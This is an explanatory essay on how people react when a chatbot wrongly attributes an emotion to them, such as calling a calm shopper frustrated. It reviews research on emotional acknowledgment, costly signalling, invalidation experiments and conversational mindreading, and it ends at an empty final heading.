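# How users react when a chatbot attributes an emotion they do not feel

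## What does it mean for a chatbot to name an emotion wrongly?

Many chatbots comment on users' feelings. Suppose a customer types "What time does the returns desk close?" and a shop's chatbot replies "I understand how frustrating this must be. The desk closes at 6 p.m." The customer was not frustrated, so the chatbot answered her question but made a false claim about how she felt. She may snap back, correct the chatbot, ignore the remark, or start to wonder whether she sounded annoyed.

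An emotion label is any wording that states or implies what another person feels. A label is wrong when it does not match what the person reports feeling. Self-report is an imperfect standard, because people misjudge their feelings and sometimes hide them, but it fits this problem because a customer who believes she is calm will react to the word "frustrating" as a calm person would, whatever a heart-rate monitor might show. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) worked from a similar premise in *SENSE-7*, where 109 employees of a large technology company rated each reply a chatbot gave them across 695 conversations. Some employees gave low ratings because of wishes they had never typed, which an outside reader of the transcript could not have known about.

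### The forms a label can take

The shop's chatbot made a direct statement, and "You sound upset" is a blunter one. "How frustrating this must be" is slightly indirect, since it describes the situation and leaves the customer to infer that she is frustrated, though she probably will.

A label can also be a question. "Are you upset about the order?" names an emotion but lets the customer say no. (An open question such as "How has this been for you?" is not a label, because it names no emotion.) A tag question falls between a statement and a question. Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin (2023), in *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication*, give the example "you're worried, aren't you?" and explain that the tag makes the claim less certain and defers to the other person, who has more right to say what she feels. People also hedge with "maybe" or "sort of", or give their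 evidence, as in "you said you felt angry". On a child-protection helpline that Concannon and colleagues discuss, an officer told a caller "you sound as though you're very upset", which tied the claim to what the officer could hear. The shop's chatbot had only seven words about opening hours to base its label on.

Reassurance implies that the listener feels a particular emotion. "Don't worry, you haven't done anything wrong" makes sense only if the listener is worried. An instruction such as "take a breath" also implies an emotion, and it tells the person to change how she feels. Both are awkward to deny because the speaker never quite stated the emotion, and because a calm person who answers "I don't need to take a breath" sounds less calm for saying so.

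OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announces an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, contains real examples of both. The company said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath.", which had left some users feeling "infantilized", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. The announcement also includes two answers to a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model began by telling the user "you're not broken". The newer one drops that line, which OpenAI presents as an improvement, but its first sentence still says that when people struggle with dating there, it isn't usually because something is wrong with them. This reassurance is easier to ignore because it is in the third person.

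OpenAI described the fault as "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", but an unwarranted assumption can still be true. Somebody who asks that question about San Francisco may well be miserable, in which case the older model guessed correctly on little evidence. A well-supported label can also be false, so a study of how people react to false labels has to find out what they felt.

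### The kinds of error

The returns customer is the simplest case, but a chatbot can also misread someone who does have feelings about the matter. The examples below are invented.

| Error | What the customer feels | What the chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion attributed to a calm person | Nothing much; she wants the closing time | "I understand how frustrating this must be." |
| Wrong valence | Relief that the refund has arrived | "I'm sorry this has been so upsetting." |
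| Wrong emotion of the same valence | Disappointment that the shoes do not fit | "I can see that you're angry." |
| Wrong intensity | Slight annoyance at a late parcel | "You must be furious." |
| Right emotion, wrong cause | Annoyance that the chatbot has asked for the order number three times | "Late parcels are so annoying." |

Valence means whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and a chatbot can get it wrong in either direction, by calling relief distress or calling distress excitement. An error within one valence, such as calling a disappointed customer angry, can also be serious to the customer, because "angry" suggests that she is blaming someone and may be about to be rude, while "disappointed" suggests neither.

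Two of the errors in the table, attributing an emotion to a calm person and overstating an emotion the person does feel, are commonly called over-reading. Chatbots have many opportunities to make these errors. In the study by Suh and colleagues, employees marked empathy as applicable to only 45.9 percent of the replies they received. That figure does not measure how often they were calm, and they had brought the chatbot personal troubles as well as writing tasks, but it suggests that in much ordinary use people do not think their feelings are at issue. A chatbot can also understate an emotion, as when it tells someone who has lost a month's rent to a billing fault, "I see you're a little annoyed."

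The wrong-cause error deserves more attention than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* distinguishes bad moods caused by an unhappy experience with the purchase from those caused by the chatbot's own failure, and investigates empathy towards each. If a customer is annoyed with the chatbot and it sympathises about the parcel instead, it has named the right emotion but responded to the wrong cause. A researcher who checks only whether the emotion word was accurate would score that reply as correct.

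A chatbot that tells a frustrated customer she is frustrated has named her emotion correctly, even if she would rather it had not. Han, Yin and Zhang studied this situation in three experiments, one of which used a live chatbot built on a large language model. *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (University of South Florida, 2026) reports that chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions often provoked resistance, and that customers then judged the chatbot less competent and the service worse. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise their emotions and respond to them. Since even an accurate label can be unwelcome, a user's irritation does not prove that the label was false, and these findings do not show how false labels affect users.

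### Terms for what people do and feel

Acknowledgment means saying that one has noticed another person's emotion, even if one has misread it. Validation treats the emotion as understandable, while invalidation treats it as mistaken, excessive or absent. A reply can acknowledge an emotion and still invalidate it, as in "I can see you're angry, but there's no reason to be." It can also validate an emotion without naming it, as in "A month is a long time to wait for a refund."

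People can also feel invalidated by a reply that doesn't mislabel their emotions. One participant in the study by Suh and colleagues told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were "kind of overwhelming". The chatbot apologised in case its reply had been overwhelming, then gave three more suggestions. The participant rated that reply "Poor", called its empathy superficial, and said it would have felt invalidating from a person in real life. Another participant, who had described struggling to support a family, was told that they seemed to face "a lot of pressure and stress" and called the reply "spot on". Avoiding any mention of feelings is therefore not automatically the safe choice when a user has just voiced one.

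Reactance is the anger and counter-argument that arise when people feel something threatens their freedom or control. The University of South Florida release uses the term for the customers' reaction in the three experiments, and includes in it the sense that somebody has crossed a boundary. Tone-policing is responding to how a person speaks, or to her supposed emotion, instead of to what she said. The shop's chatbot would have been tone-policing if it had answered "Let's keep this calm" without giving the closing time.

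Scripted empathy consists of stock phrases of sympathy used regardless of the individual case. Concannon and colleagues reproduce a conversation from a 2018 chatbot competition in which a person says they are not well, and the chatbot asks what they do for a living. The person explains that they have a fever, and the chatbot says it is sorry to hear that. When the person mentions a cold as well, the chatbot repeats the same words, and the person replies with three angry faces.

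Those faces are also a small example of escalation, an observable rise in hostility during a conversation. In that exchange, the chatbot changed the subject and then repeated itself, and either could explain the anger, but it did not name an emotion wrongly. Escalation differs from lower trust or satisfaction, which people report afterwards and may never have shown. A customer may leave without complaint and never return, or swear at the chatbot and still give it top marks after receiving a refund.

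Psychologists use the term "misattribution of arousal" when people mistake the source of their own feeling, as when someone whose heart is pounding from climbing stairs takes it for anger at a colleague. The term doesn't cover a chatbot's wrong label, because the chatbot is the one making the mistake.

### Which comparison answers which question

Studies of whether an emotion label does harm test different things depending on what they compare it with. Comparing wrong labels with right ones tests whether accuracy matters. Comparing wrong labels with replies that address the content of a message but don't mention emotion tests whether the chatbot would have done better not to name one. Comparing all labels, right or wrong, with no label tests a general policy of mentioning feelings.

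The first of these comparisons barely applies to the returns customer. She has no strong emotion for a correct label to name, and "you seem calm" would be an odd thing to tell her. Over-reading can therefore only be judged sensibly against a plain answer about the closing time. All the comparisons apply to the customer who is disappointed and is told that she is angry, and they may give different results. Saying "angry" could work less well than saying "disappointed" but better than naming no emotion.

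In *Emotional acknowledgment* (2021), Yu, Berg and Zlatev reported that labeling another person's emotion generally raised trust. Even a wrong label earned more trust than no acknowledgment when it called a positive emotion negative, but not when it called a negative emotion positive. This is the right comparison for asking whether silence is better than a wrong label, although it concerns human speakers and measures trust. In some of the experiments, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants watched videos of two actors in a workplace break room, so they were judging a label applied to someone else.

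Concannon and colleagues observe that chatbot research has more often compared a neutral chatbot with one that adds prepared expressions of sympathy. That comparison suits a company deciding whether to install the sympathetic version. It shows little about the effect of wrong labels, because the result depends on how often the added sentences fit, which varies between systems. A fair test of a single wrong label would keep the rest of the reply identical. The chatbot that answered "I am not well" with a question about the person's job does not count as a case of leaving only the emotion unacknowledged, since it also ignored the content of the message.

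Studies often record trust or satisfaction but seldom escalation, which further limits the evidence. In the data of Suh and colleagues, conversations with at least one poorly rated reply ended with an overall empathy rating about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. Users in those conversations also wrote longer messages, about 190 characters compared with 141. They may have been quarrelling or patiently explaining, and character counts cannot show which. Counting emotional words is not much more reliable. Concannon and colleagues point out that "I hate that you're going through this" and "I hate you" would both raise an anger score. They found very few studies of machine empathy that used the conversations themselves as data.

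Research on human teams comes closer to measuring escalation. *Getting to the Heart of Conflict* reports two laboratory experiments with 496 three-person teams, whose members negotiated over matters such as hiring and class length with partly conflicting interests. One member acknowledged the others' emotions in some teams but not in the rest. For the first experiment, the researchers combined ratings of negative expression on video with an analysis of the teams' language. Teams whose leader acknowledged emotions expressed less negativity, with a standardised effect of −0.25 and a 95 percent interval from −0.40 to −0.09, according to the *Online Appendix for Getting to the Heart of the Conflict*. The experiment compared labelling emotions with not labelling them, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong labels. Each team also received only a single score, which cannot show at which remark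 tempers rose or fell. In the second experiment, acknowledging emotions helped when the team's leader did it but not when a peer did. A shop's chatbot has no rank over its customer, so the result for leaders may not apply to it.

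## What happens when one person misnames another's emotion?

The evidence that misnaming someone's emotion can be better than saying nothing comes from research on people at work. Alisa Yu began this research as a doctoral student at Stanford, after nurses in a children's intensive care unit told her that they built trust by saying aloud that a young patient was afraid or stressed (Kinni, *All the Feels*, 2021). In all six studies she ran with Justin Berg and Julian Zlatev, including a field study of hospital employees, acknowledging someone's emotion increased trust.

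The research concerns emotions that people show without words, for instance by frowning or grinning. A chatbot can't see the facial expression of a customer who types a question about opening hours, so the findings may not apply to her.

### The costly-signal argument

Yu, Berg and Zlatev explain the gain in trust with costly signalling, a theory the evolutionary biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s. His example was the peacock's tail. Fanning out the tail attracts predators as well as mates, and a weak bird is less likely to survive. A peahen can therefore treat the display as reliable evidence of fitness.

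In an office, for example, a supervisor who sees an employee frowning after a meeting could easily walk past. If she says "You look upset", she may have to spend half an hour listening or get drawn into a quarrel between colleagues. A supervisor who doesn't care about the employee has little reason to take that on, so the employee can infer that this one is probably willing to spend time and effort on his needs, and he trusts her more.

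In a simplified version of the argument, let *c* be the burden a supervisor expects from getting involved, *b*₁ what a caring supervisor gains by helping, and *b*₂ what an indifferent supervisor gains by looking considerate. The employee can tell the two supervisors apart when *b*₂ < *c* < *b*₁, because only the caring one will make the remark. If *c* falls to almost nothing, the indifferent supervisor will make it too, and the employee learns nothing about who cares.

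The argument implies that acknowledging distress should earn more trust than acknowledging happiness, because an unhappy colleague is likely to need more from whoever speaks up. Yu, Berg and Zlatev found this pattern. Participants also thought that acknowledging an emotion took time and effort, and this perception went with higher trust. This fits the theory but doesn't establish the cause. Somebody who mentions a colleague's frown looks attentive, and attentiveness could make people rate her as both more generous with her time and more trustworthy.

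Other researchers have used the same theory to explain apologies. *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) tested a model that assumes a person who did harm by accident is more motivated to repair the relationship than one who did it on purpose. Such a person should be more willing to give something up to apologize, so the sacrifice would help the victim judge whether the apology is sincere. Apologies and remarks about someone's feelings are both easy to make, and the theory holds that their value comes from what the speaker gives up or risks.

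### Which mistakes people forgave

The theory also offers a reason why some wrong labels might do little harm. Suppose a colleague is pleased with how a meeting went, and somebody says, "You seem upset." She can still tell that the speaker was prepared to hear bad news and perhaps to help. If she is miserable and the speaker says, "You seem happy," he has risked very little. Worse, she must contradict him before she can get any support.

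Calling a happy person upset earned more trust than saying nothing, but calling an unhappy person happy did not. Kinni's article puts this finding under the heading "Better to Be Wrong Than Silent", which is true only of the first error.

Yu told Kinni that there was a "trust penalty" for calling an unhappy person happy and "virtually no penalty" for calling a happy person upset. She seems to have been comparing these errors with correct labels, since she was answering the common belief that people punish inaccuracy. "Virtually no penalty" would also be an odd way to compare the second error with silence, because that error earned more trust than silence did. On that reading, speakers who called a happy person upset lost almost no trust by being wrong. Speakers who called an unhappy person happy were trusted less than those who labeled the emotion correctly and no more than those who said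 nothing, though possibly just as much.

Both errors swap a pleasant feeling for an unpleasant one or the reverse, but the returns customer felt neither. Her case most resembles that of the happy colleague, since each is offered support she doesn't need. The customer may be less forgiving, though. The colleague knows that the speaker looked at her face and drew a conclusion, even if a poor one. A customer who asks when a desk closes and is told about her frustration has reason to suspect that the chatbot would have written the same thing to anyone. Comparing positive and negative labels also doesn't show how people react when a speaker calls a disappointed person angry or overstates a mild annoyance, since the valence is right in both cases.

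In *What's the Best Way to Build Trust at Work*, Yu, Zlatev and Berg (2023) discuss when acknowledging feelings can backfire and how to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before trying it. They do not recommend naming feelings at every opportunity.

### Judging from the sofa

Participants in the video experiments were onlookers, so they could judge whether the speaker seemed kind without having to decide whether to correct him or wonder what expression they had shown.

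The position of the person misread is different, and Yu's other work suggests one way in which it matters. In the third chapter of *Emotional acknowledgment in organizations* (2021), her dissertation, she investigated how people use such remarks as feedback to change their own self-presentation. If a colleague tells me that I seem annoyed, I may soften my voice in the next meeting. That is useful when I was annoyed and hadn't realised that it showed. When I was calm, I have started managing an impression on the strength of somebody else's mistake, and I may do so while still rating the person who made it as trustworthy. A viewer watching two actors has no such adjustment to make, and a trust rating would miss it anyway. (Experiments in which people receive invalidating replies themselves come nearer to the experience of being misread.)

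The hospital study at least involved real colleagues, but an employee can interpret a supervisor's clumsy remark using other evidence about whether the supervisor cares. A first-time visitor to a shop's website has only the conversation with the chatbot to judge by.

### What the speaker could have said instead

Silence about someone's emotion is easy to define but surprisingly hard to stage in an experiment. If an employee is visibly distressed and her manager talks about the budget, she will probably notice the omission. Yu told Kinni that doing nothing is the worst response a leader can make when employees feel bad. Telling a calm customer that the desk closes at 6 p.m. omits nothing, because there is no distress to acknowledge.

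Yu, Berg and Zlatev also compared naming the emotion with naming the situation behind it. In Yu's examples, quoted by Kinni, one speaker says the other person looked upset after a meeting and asks how she is feeling about it, while another says the meeting seemed to go poorly and asks how she is thinking about it. People trusted the first speaker more. Yu's explanation is that emotions are close to a person's sense of self, so mentioning them humanises and validates her in a way that discussing the meeting doesn't.

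This result counts against the advice that a speaker should always talk about circumstances and not feelings. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because the advantage of naming an emotion might shrink or reverse when the emotion is the wrong one. A remark about the situation can also be wrong (perhaps the meeting went well), but it makes no claim about the listener's mind. Yu's two examples also differ in more than the label. One ends with an open question about feeling and the other with an open question about thinking, so both invite the listener to correct the speaker, unlike a statement such as "I understand how frustrating this must be."

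### Later experiments with teams

*Getting to the Heart of Conflict* extends the research from trust to behaviour during a dispute. Its team experiments use a scale from Yu, Berg and Zlatev to check that acknowledgment took place. Members rated, for instance, whether a person had "named the emotions that he/she saw me showing". This item is worded as if the member had shown an emotion, and a member whose leader had called her angry when she was bored would have no obvious way to record the error. The leaders responded to the emotions they thought they saw, and presumably misread some of them. The experiments therefore compare a habit of mentioning feelings, including any errors the leaders made, with a habit of avoiding the subject.

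According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *When your employee feels angry sad or dejected*, researchers in a 190-team experiment gave leaders suggested remarks that included both emotion labels, such as "Hey, I notice you seem to be down", and open questions, such as "How are you feeling about that decision?" A team that calmed down may have responded to an open question rather than a label.

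Leaders in the comparison teams had instructions not to acknowledge emotions but did not fully comply. Observers counted an average of 0.76 acknowledgments in those teams, compared with 3.55 in the others. To check whether the instruction made leaders stiff, the researchers examined transcripts and found no significant difference in how much the leaders spoke, how often they used filler words or how often they stumbled, according to the appendix to *Getting to the Heart of the Conflict*. The appendix also reports that Yu, Berg and Zlatev found similar effects when the comparison speaker acknowledged thoughts instead of emotions, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from comparing acknowledgment with an artificial silence.

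The appendix also contains five online studies in which people read about a negotiation at work and predicted how the team would behave. The table compares their predictions with the results from live teams. Higher numbers mean stronger negative emotion on a seven-point scale.

| Who supplied the rating | Sample | No acknowledgment | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers of live teams, first experiment | 142 teams with usable video | 2.40 | 1.98 |
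| Observers of live teams, second experiment | 306 teams | 3.39 | 3.05 |
| Members of live teams, second experiment | 306 teams | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Readers of scenario A | 498 people | 4.18 | 2.71 |
| Readers of scenario B | 402 people | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| Readers of scenario C | 635 people | 4.29 | 3.35 |
| Readers of scenario D | 649 people | 4.01 | 2.85 |
| Readers of scenario E | 620 people | 4.32 | 3.19 |

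Readers expected acknowledgment to make at least twice as much difference as observers saw in live teams. The wording may explain part of the gap. In scenario A, the leader who stayed silent "tend[ed] to avoid acknowledging your emotions", which describes a rather cold person. A manager who simply keeps to the agenda might have seemed less bad. The researchers pooled all seven studies and found a standardised difference of −0.58, with a 95 percent interval from −0.83 to −0.33, but they advised caution about its exact size because the results varied so much. The live teams are a better guide to how a real conversation will go.

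The effects in those live experiments were modest. In the second experiment, members did not report significantly less negativity, even though observers saw less of it. Teams could earn between 1,350 and 1,650 points, depending on how well they traded off their interests. Teams in which someone acknowledged emotions earned 28 points more in the first experiment and about 12 more in the second, and only the first difference was statistically significant. In both experiments, members said they had considered each other's ideas more thoroughly when someone acknowledged emotions.

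The evidence that acknowledgment worked for leaders but not for peers is also mixed. The finding held when the researchers combined their measures of negativity and when they used the team's language alone, but it did not reach significance with only observers' ratings or only members' ratings. People who read the scenarios expected a peer's acknowledgment to help too, though somewhat less than a leader's. A speaker without authority may therefore still do some good by mentioning feelings, but the evidence for this comes mostly from people imagining the situation.

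Scenario E is relevant to speakers who misjudge the cause of an emotion. The researchers varied whether the negative feeling concerned the issues under negotiation, the people in the room, or something unrelated to either, and the expected benefit of acknowledging it was about the same in every case. A leader may not need to know the cause of a bad mood to mention it usefully. But the leader in the scenario only noticed that people might be feeling something. He did not name a wrong cause, as a chatbot does when it blames a late parcel for annoyance that the chatbot provoked.

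Lindy Greer and Christina Bradley found that higher-ranked team members are more likely to acknowledge the emotions of people below them, according to Sanger Leadership Center's *Why Acknowledging Emotions Improves Team Performance* (2026). When a junior member acknowledges a senior colleague's emotions, it encourages reciprocity and can improve the team's performance. A chatbot serving a customer is closer to the junior member, if it has a rank at all, but reciprocity is unlikely because few customers will ask how the chatbot feels.

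### Mindreading in couples

Couples often claim to know each other's feelings without an experimenter asking them to. In *The Topography of Marital Conflict*, John Gottman, Howard Markman and Clifford Notarius (1977) studied married couples as they tried to resolve a real disagreement. They coded the content of each partner's speech separately from its nonverbal delivery. One of their categories was mindreading, in which a speaker attributes thoughts, feelings or motives to the other person. "You get tense whenever my mother visits" would be an example.

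The speaker's delivery strongly affected the partner's response. Partners tended to agree and say more when the mindreading was neutral or warm, much as if they were answering a question. They tended to disagree when it came with a sneer or a cold voice, as people do when defending themselves. Unhappy couples delivered more of their mindreading negatively.

This research follows a conversation from one remark to the next, so it comes closer to studying escalation than any trust rating does. But disagreement is not always hostile, and a remark could be coded as mindreading even if it was true. A husband may reject an accurate account of his mood because he dislikes the way his wife delivered it. The findings are therefore partly evidence about labels that are correct but unwelcome. They also show that the same words can work as an inquiry or an accusation.

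Research on help at work suggests the same thing. Washington State University's *Emotional expressions shape how help is received in the workplace* (2025) describes a study led by Stephen Lee, which found that people were more likely to see a helper's motives as genuine when the helper expressed sympathy or gratitude, and questioned those motives when the helper expressed pride or contempt. Lee studied the feelings that helpers show rather than those they attribute to others, but a person who hears "You seem upset" also has to judge the speaker's motives and will use whatever signs are available.

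Typed conversation lacks many of the signs that show how a remark is meant, including tone of voice. A customer who reads "You seem upset" has to imagine the tone, and if she is already irritated with the chatbot, she may well imagine a patronising one. The company has much less control over that tone than over the chatbot's words.

### Who gets to say what someone feels

People ordinarily treat a person as the authority on her own feelings. John Heritage, a sociologist who studies recorded conversation, described how this complicates sympathy in *Territories of knowledge, territories of experience* (2011). When someone reports an experience, such as a bereavement or a marvellous holiday, a good listener should respond with feeling. But the listener wasn't there, so she lacks the right to describe the experience as if it were her own. Listeners may get around this by asking a further question,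 mentioning a similar experience of their own, or saying what the experience must have been like.

"How frustrating this must be" belongs to the last group. "Must" presents the emotion as an inference from what the other person has said. Between friends, the inference usually follows an account of what happened. For example, one friend describes spending three hours on hold to an airline, and the other says it must have been maddening. The chatbot uses the same sympathetic form, but the returns customer has not told it anything that would support the inference.

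Psychotherapists describe clients' feelings to them as part of their job. They often do this through what conversation analysts call a formulation, a restatement of the gist or implication of what the client has been saying. For example, after a client has spent ten minutes talking about her sister's unanswered phone calls, the therapist might say, "So you were angry with her." Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as Conversational Objects*, argued that the other person is expected to confirm or reject a formulation, and that confirming it is easier.

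Clients therefore tend to reject a label gently. A client whose therapist calls her angry may pause, say "well, yes, in a way", and only then explain that she wasn't so much angry as tired of always being the one to ring. A competent therapist will then use "tired" instead. A wrong label can even help in therapy, because the client finds out what she feels by explaining why the therapist's word doesn't fit.

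That good outcome depends on conditions that a shop's chatbot usually can't meet. The client came to talk about her feelings, and she expects the therapist to guess and revise over many sessions. She also has another emotion to offer as a correction. The calm customer doesn't, and the conversation has shifted from the returns desk to her.

If agreeing is easier than objecting, some people will let a wrong label pass, or say "I suppose so" and move on. The number of users who object in chat logs is therefore at best a minimum for the number the chatbot misread.

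### Does the argument carry over to a chatbot?

A supervisor who says "You look upset" may give up an afternoon as a result, while a chatbot only adds a few words to its reply and can say the same thing to thousands of other customers at once. In the terms used above, *c* is close to zero for the chatbot, so any company that gains a little from seeming considerate will have its chatbot say this whether or not the company intends to help. A customer who understands this should learn almost nothing about the company's goodwill from the label. She also has no reason to excuse a wrong label as a risk the speaker took for her.

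One objection is that speakers can earn trust without taking on a real burden. The people in Yu's videos were actors, and the leaders in the team experiments were following instructions. Viewers and team members still responded well, presumably because the remarks looked voluntary and seemed to come from people who might get drawn in. Trust depends on the burden the listener thinks the speaker is accepting. So a customer who thinks she is typing to a human agent could give a chatbot as much credit for a wrong label as she would give a person, but that credit should largely disappear if she knows the label comes from a machine.

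A company could also back the chatbot's sympathy with something that costs money, such as a call from a human agent within the hour or a refund it was not obliged to pay. But the call or refund would then be the evidence of goodwill, and the customer would receive the same evidence if the reply never mentioned her feelings. Costly signalling therefore gives the company a reason to help, but no separate reason to have the chatbot name an emotion.

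Words that take no effort to say can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing. Drivers believe a stranger who says a bridge is closed because he has no reason to lie. Similarly, when a customer asks a chatbot for a store's closing time, both the store and the customer want the answer to be right. Their interests diverge in a dispute over a refund, so the customer learns less from the chatbot's expression of concern. Strong feelings are also most likely in these disputes.

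Acknowledging an emotion may work through something that requires no sacrifice from the speaker. *Getting to the Heart of Conflict* proposes that acknowledgment helps people feel seen and valued, and gives them an opening to argue for what they want. A chatbot might achieve both by showing that it has taken in what a customer wrote. But feeling seen depends more on accuracy than appreciating an offer of support does. A happy colleague who hears "You seem upset" can appreciate the concern, but she can hardly feel that the speaker has seen her. If a chatbot can make people feel seen but can't show sacrifice, its acknowledgment lacks the part that explains why people tolerate errors.

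The costly-signal argument only partly explains the resistance that Han, Yin and Zhang found among customers whose emotions a chatbot had named correctly. If the labels had merely been worthless as signals, the customers should have been indifferent. Their resistance suggests that a machine's remark about feelings can burden the person who receives it, a possibility the argument leaves out because it focuses on the burden to the speaker.

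A direct test would give people identical conversations, tell half of them that a human wrote the replies and the other half that a chatbot did, and vary whether the reply names their emotion correctly, names it wrongly or does not name it. Participants should include happy, unhappy and calm people, who report their own feelings before they read the reply. If Yu, Berg and Zlatev are right about why people forgive being called upset, that mistake should have a smaller advantage over naming no emotion when people believe that a chatbot made it, and a drop in how much the reply seems to demand of its writer should account for the difference. If the advantage stays the same size, that perceived demand does not explain why people forgive the mistake, and they could be more tolerant of a chatbot's mistakes than the theory predicts.

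## Why does a wrong label feel invalidating?

A customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "You charged my card twice on 3 May. Please refund one payment." She is calm because other shops have refunded the same mistake within a day. The chatbot replies, "I understand how upsetting this must be. Your feelings matter to us." This replaces her concern about money with a feeling she doesn't recognise. The reply also doesn't mention the two payments, so she will probably conclude that the chatbot took in nothing she wrote.

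If a wrong label feels invalidating because it suggests that the user's message went unread, it should do more harm when it replaces an answer than when it comes with one. For example, a customer who asks when the returns desk closes has less reason to think her message went unread if the chatbot mislabels her emotion but also gives her the closing time.

The harm should also depend on whether an attentive reader could have made the same mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

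odds that the sympathy is automatic, after the label = odds before × (chance of the label if automatic ÷ chance of the label if attentive)

Suppose the returns customer at first thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be attentive or to add sympathy automatically. An automatic chatbot might wrongly call her frustrated nine times in ten, while an attentive one might do so once in twenty. If the chatbot makes this mistake, the odds that its sympathy is automatic rise to 18 to 1. Now suppose another customer starts with the same even odds and complains at length about shoes that don't fit, and the chatbot calls her angry when she is disappointed. If an automatic chatbot would say "angry" three times in ten and an attentive one twice in ten, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, and customers don't calculate such odds, but people tend to excuse mistakes they can imagine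 making themselves.

### Dismissing a feeling and inventing one

Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, defined invalidation as communicating that a person is wrong in how she describes or analyses her own experience, according to *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022). In the classic case, a parent tells a frightened child there is nothing to be afraid of. Psychologists usually use the term for this kind of denial, rather than for attributing an emotion the person doesn't feel.

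The customer with the double charge has no distress to dismiss, and she hasn't described her feelings, so the chatbot's first reply doesn't contradict her. But if she writes, "I'm not upset, I just want the refund," and the chatbot answers, "It's completely okay to feel upset," it has told her that she is wrong about her own experience, which meets Linehan's definition.

Some wrong labels are immediately close to the classic case of invalidation. Calling an unhappy person happy ignores her real feeling, and telling someone who has lost a month's rent that she seems "a little annoyed" understates it. This may be another reason why, in the trust experiments by Yu, Berg and Zlatev, a wrong label earned more trust than silence only when it called a happy person upset.

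### What dismissive replies do

The main experiments on invalidation tested replies to feelings that people actually had, so they apply to wrong labels only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for calm users.

Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave undergraduates a stressful maths task and responded with either validating or invalidating feedback. According to Kuo and colleagues' summary, negative feeling, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating that rises with arousal) all increased significantly in the students who received invalidating feedback. In those who received validating feedback, negative feeling didn't change significantly, heart rate fell, and skin conductance rose less steeply.

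The experiment had only those two groups, so it could not show whether validation had helped or invalidation had hurt. In *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added a third group that received no feedback. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, volunteers in two of the groups told the experimenter how they felt about the task. She responded for about two minutes with prepared statements modelled on Shenk and Fruzzetti's, validating for one group and invalidating for the other. The validating statements included "lots of people have said that they felt that way", and the invalidating ones included "you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this". The third group described their feelings in an online form.

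| Outcome | Validating feedback | No feedback | Invalidating feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the experimenter understood and accepted their responses (1 to 5) | 4.75 | 4.18 | 2.26 |
| Felt safe during the task (1 to 4) | 3.83 | 3.77 | 3.27 |
| Would not take part again (number of people) | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Heart rate also rose in the invalidated group relative to the group without feedback, by a little over half a beat per minute at each successive measurement. Validation did no better than no feedback on safety, willingness to return or heart rate. Greville-Harris and colleagues concluded that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation.

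That conclusion supports having a chatbot simply answer the question, but the evidence for it has gaps. The third group had no conversation, so the study didn't test how people react when a listener hears about their stress and then changes the subject. This group also had lower skin conductance than both other groups, perhaps because talking to an experimenter is arousing whatever she says. The invalidated volunteers reported more negative feeling than the validated ones, but not significantly more than those who got no feedback. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists negative feeling as a difference from both groups.

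Benitez, Howard and Cheavens (2020), in *The effect of validation and invalidation on positive and negative affective experiences*, ran three experiments at Ohio State University in which 307 students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time when they had felt intense anger. Their stories included thefts, unfaithful partners and trouble with roommates. The students then described the experience aloud to an experimenter, who followed a flexible script to validate or dismiss their feelings. According to the university's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020), validated students regained the positive feelings they had lost while writing, and invalidated students did not. In the two experiments that tracked mood, validated students' moods recovered, while invalidated students' moods generally kept getting worse. Negative emotions did not differ significantly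 between the groups.

Of the replies in these experiments, the invalidating line "That doesn't sound like anger" comes closest to a wrong label, because it disputes the student's own word for what she felt. Another invalidating line, "Why would that make you so angry?", accepts the word but questions whether the feeling is reasonable. The published comparison groups both kinds of reply together, so it can't show which kind caused the harm.

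Kuo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a computer delivered the feedback. They played 126 students a recording that asked them to imagine a rejection, such as a mother's disappointment at low exam marks, and had them rate twelve emotions. A screen then showed each student's strongest emotion and, for ten seconds, a message that either 90 percent or only 10 percent of others had reported similarly. Each student saw both messages. Mood improved from 4.34 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 9 after the 10 percent message, which was meant to be invalidating, and barely changed after the validating one.

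Kuo and colleagues suggest that the message may have relieved students after the recording, or surprised or interested them. It was also a weak form of invalidation, because it repeated the student's own label correctly and only called the feeling unusual, which some people may like to hear. The experiment suggests that a brief statistic on a screen has much less effect than an experimenter saying that you shouldn't be so stressed, but it doesn't show that computers can't invalidate people.

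### Being misunderstood outside the laboratory

Medical consultations are a closer parallel to a chatbot's sympathy, because the doctor usually means well. Greville-Harris and colleagues describe earlier research on patients whose symptoms have no clear medical explanation. When a doctor reassures these patients that they have no underlying disease, they may feel that the doctor hasn't listened. If the doctor calls the symptoms normal without engaging with their worries, they may go into more detail to get the doctor's attention. Like the customer with the double charge, these patients seem to take a kind remark that doesn't fit as a sign that the other person missed what they said.

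Feeling invalidated also goes with worse moods in daily life. In *Perceived emotion invalidation predicts daily affect and stressors*, 86 people reported how much they felt others invalidated their emotions, then recorded their feelings seven times a day for a week. Those who felt more invalidated were less positive in general, and more negative around people they weren't close to, such as co-workers and acquaintances. The second finding may extend to a shop's chatbot, which is at least as distant as an acquaintance. But the study can't show that invalidation causes worse moods, because people in low spirits may also be quicker to feel invalidated.

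### Does it matter that the reply comes from a machine?

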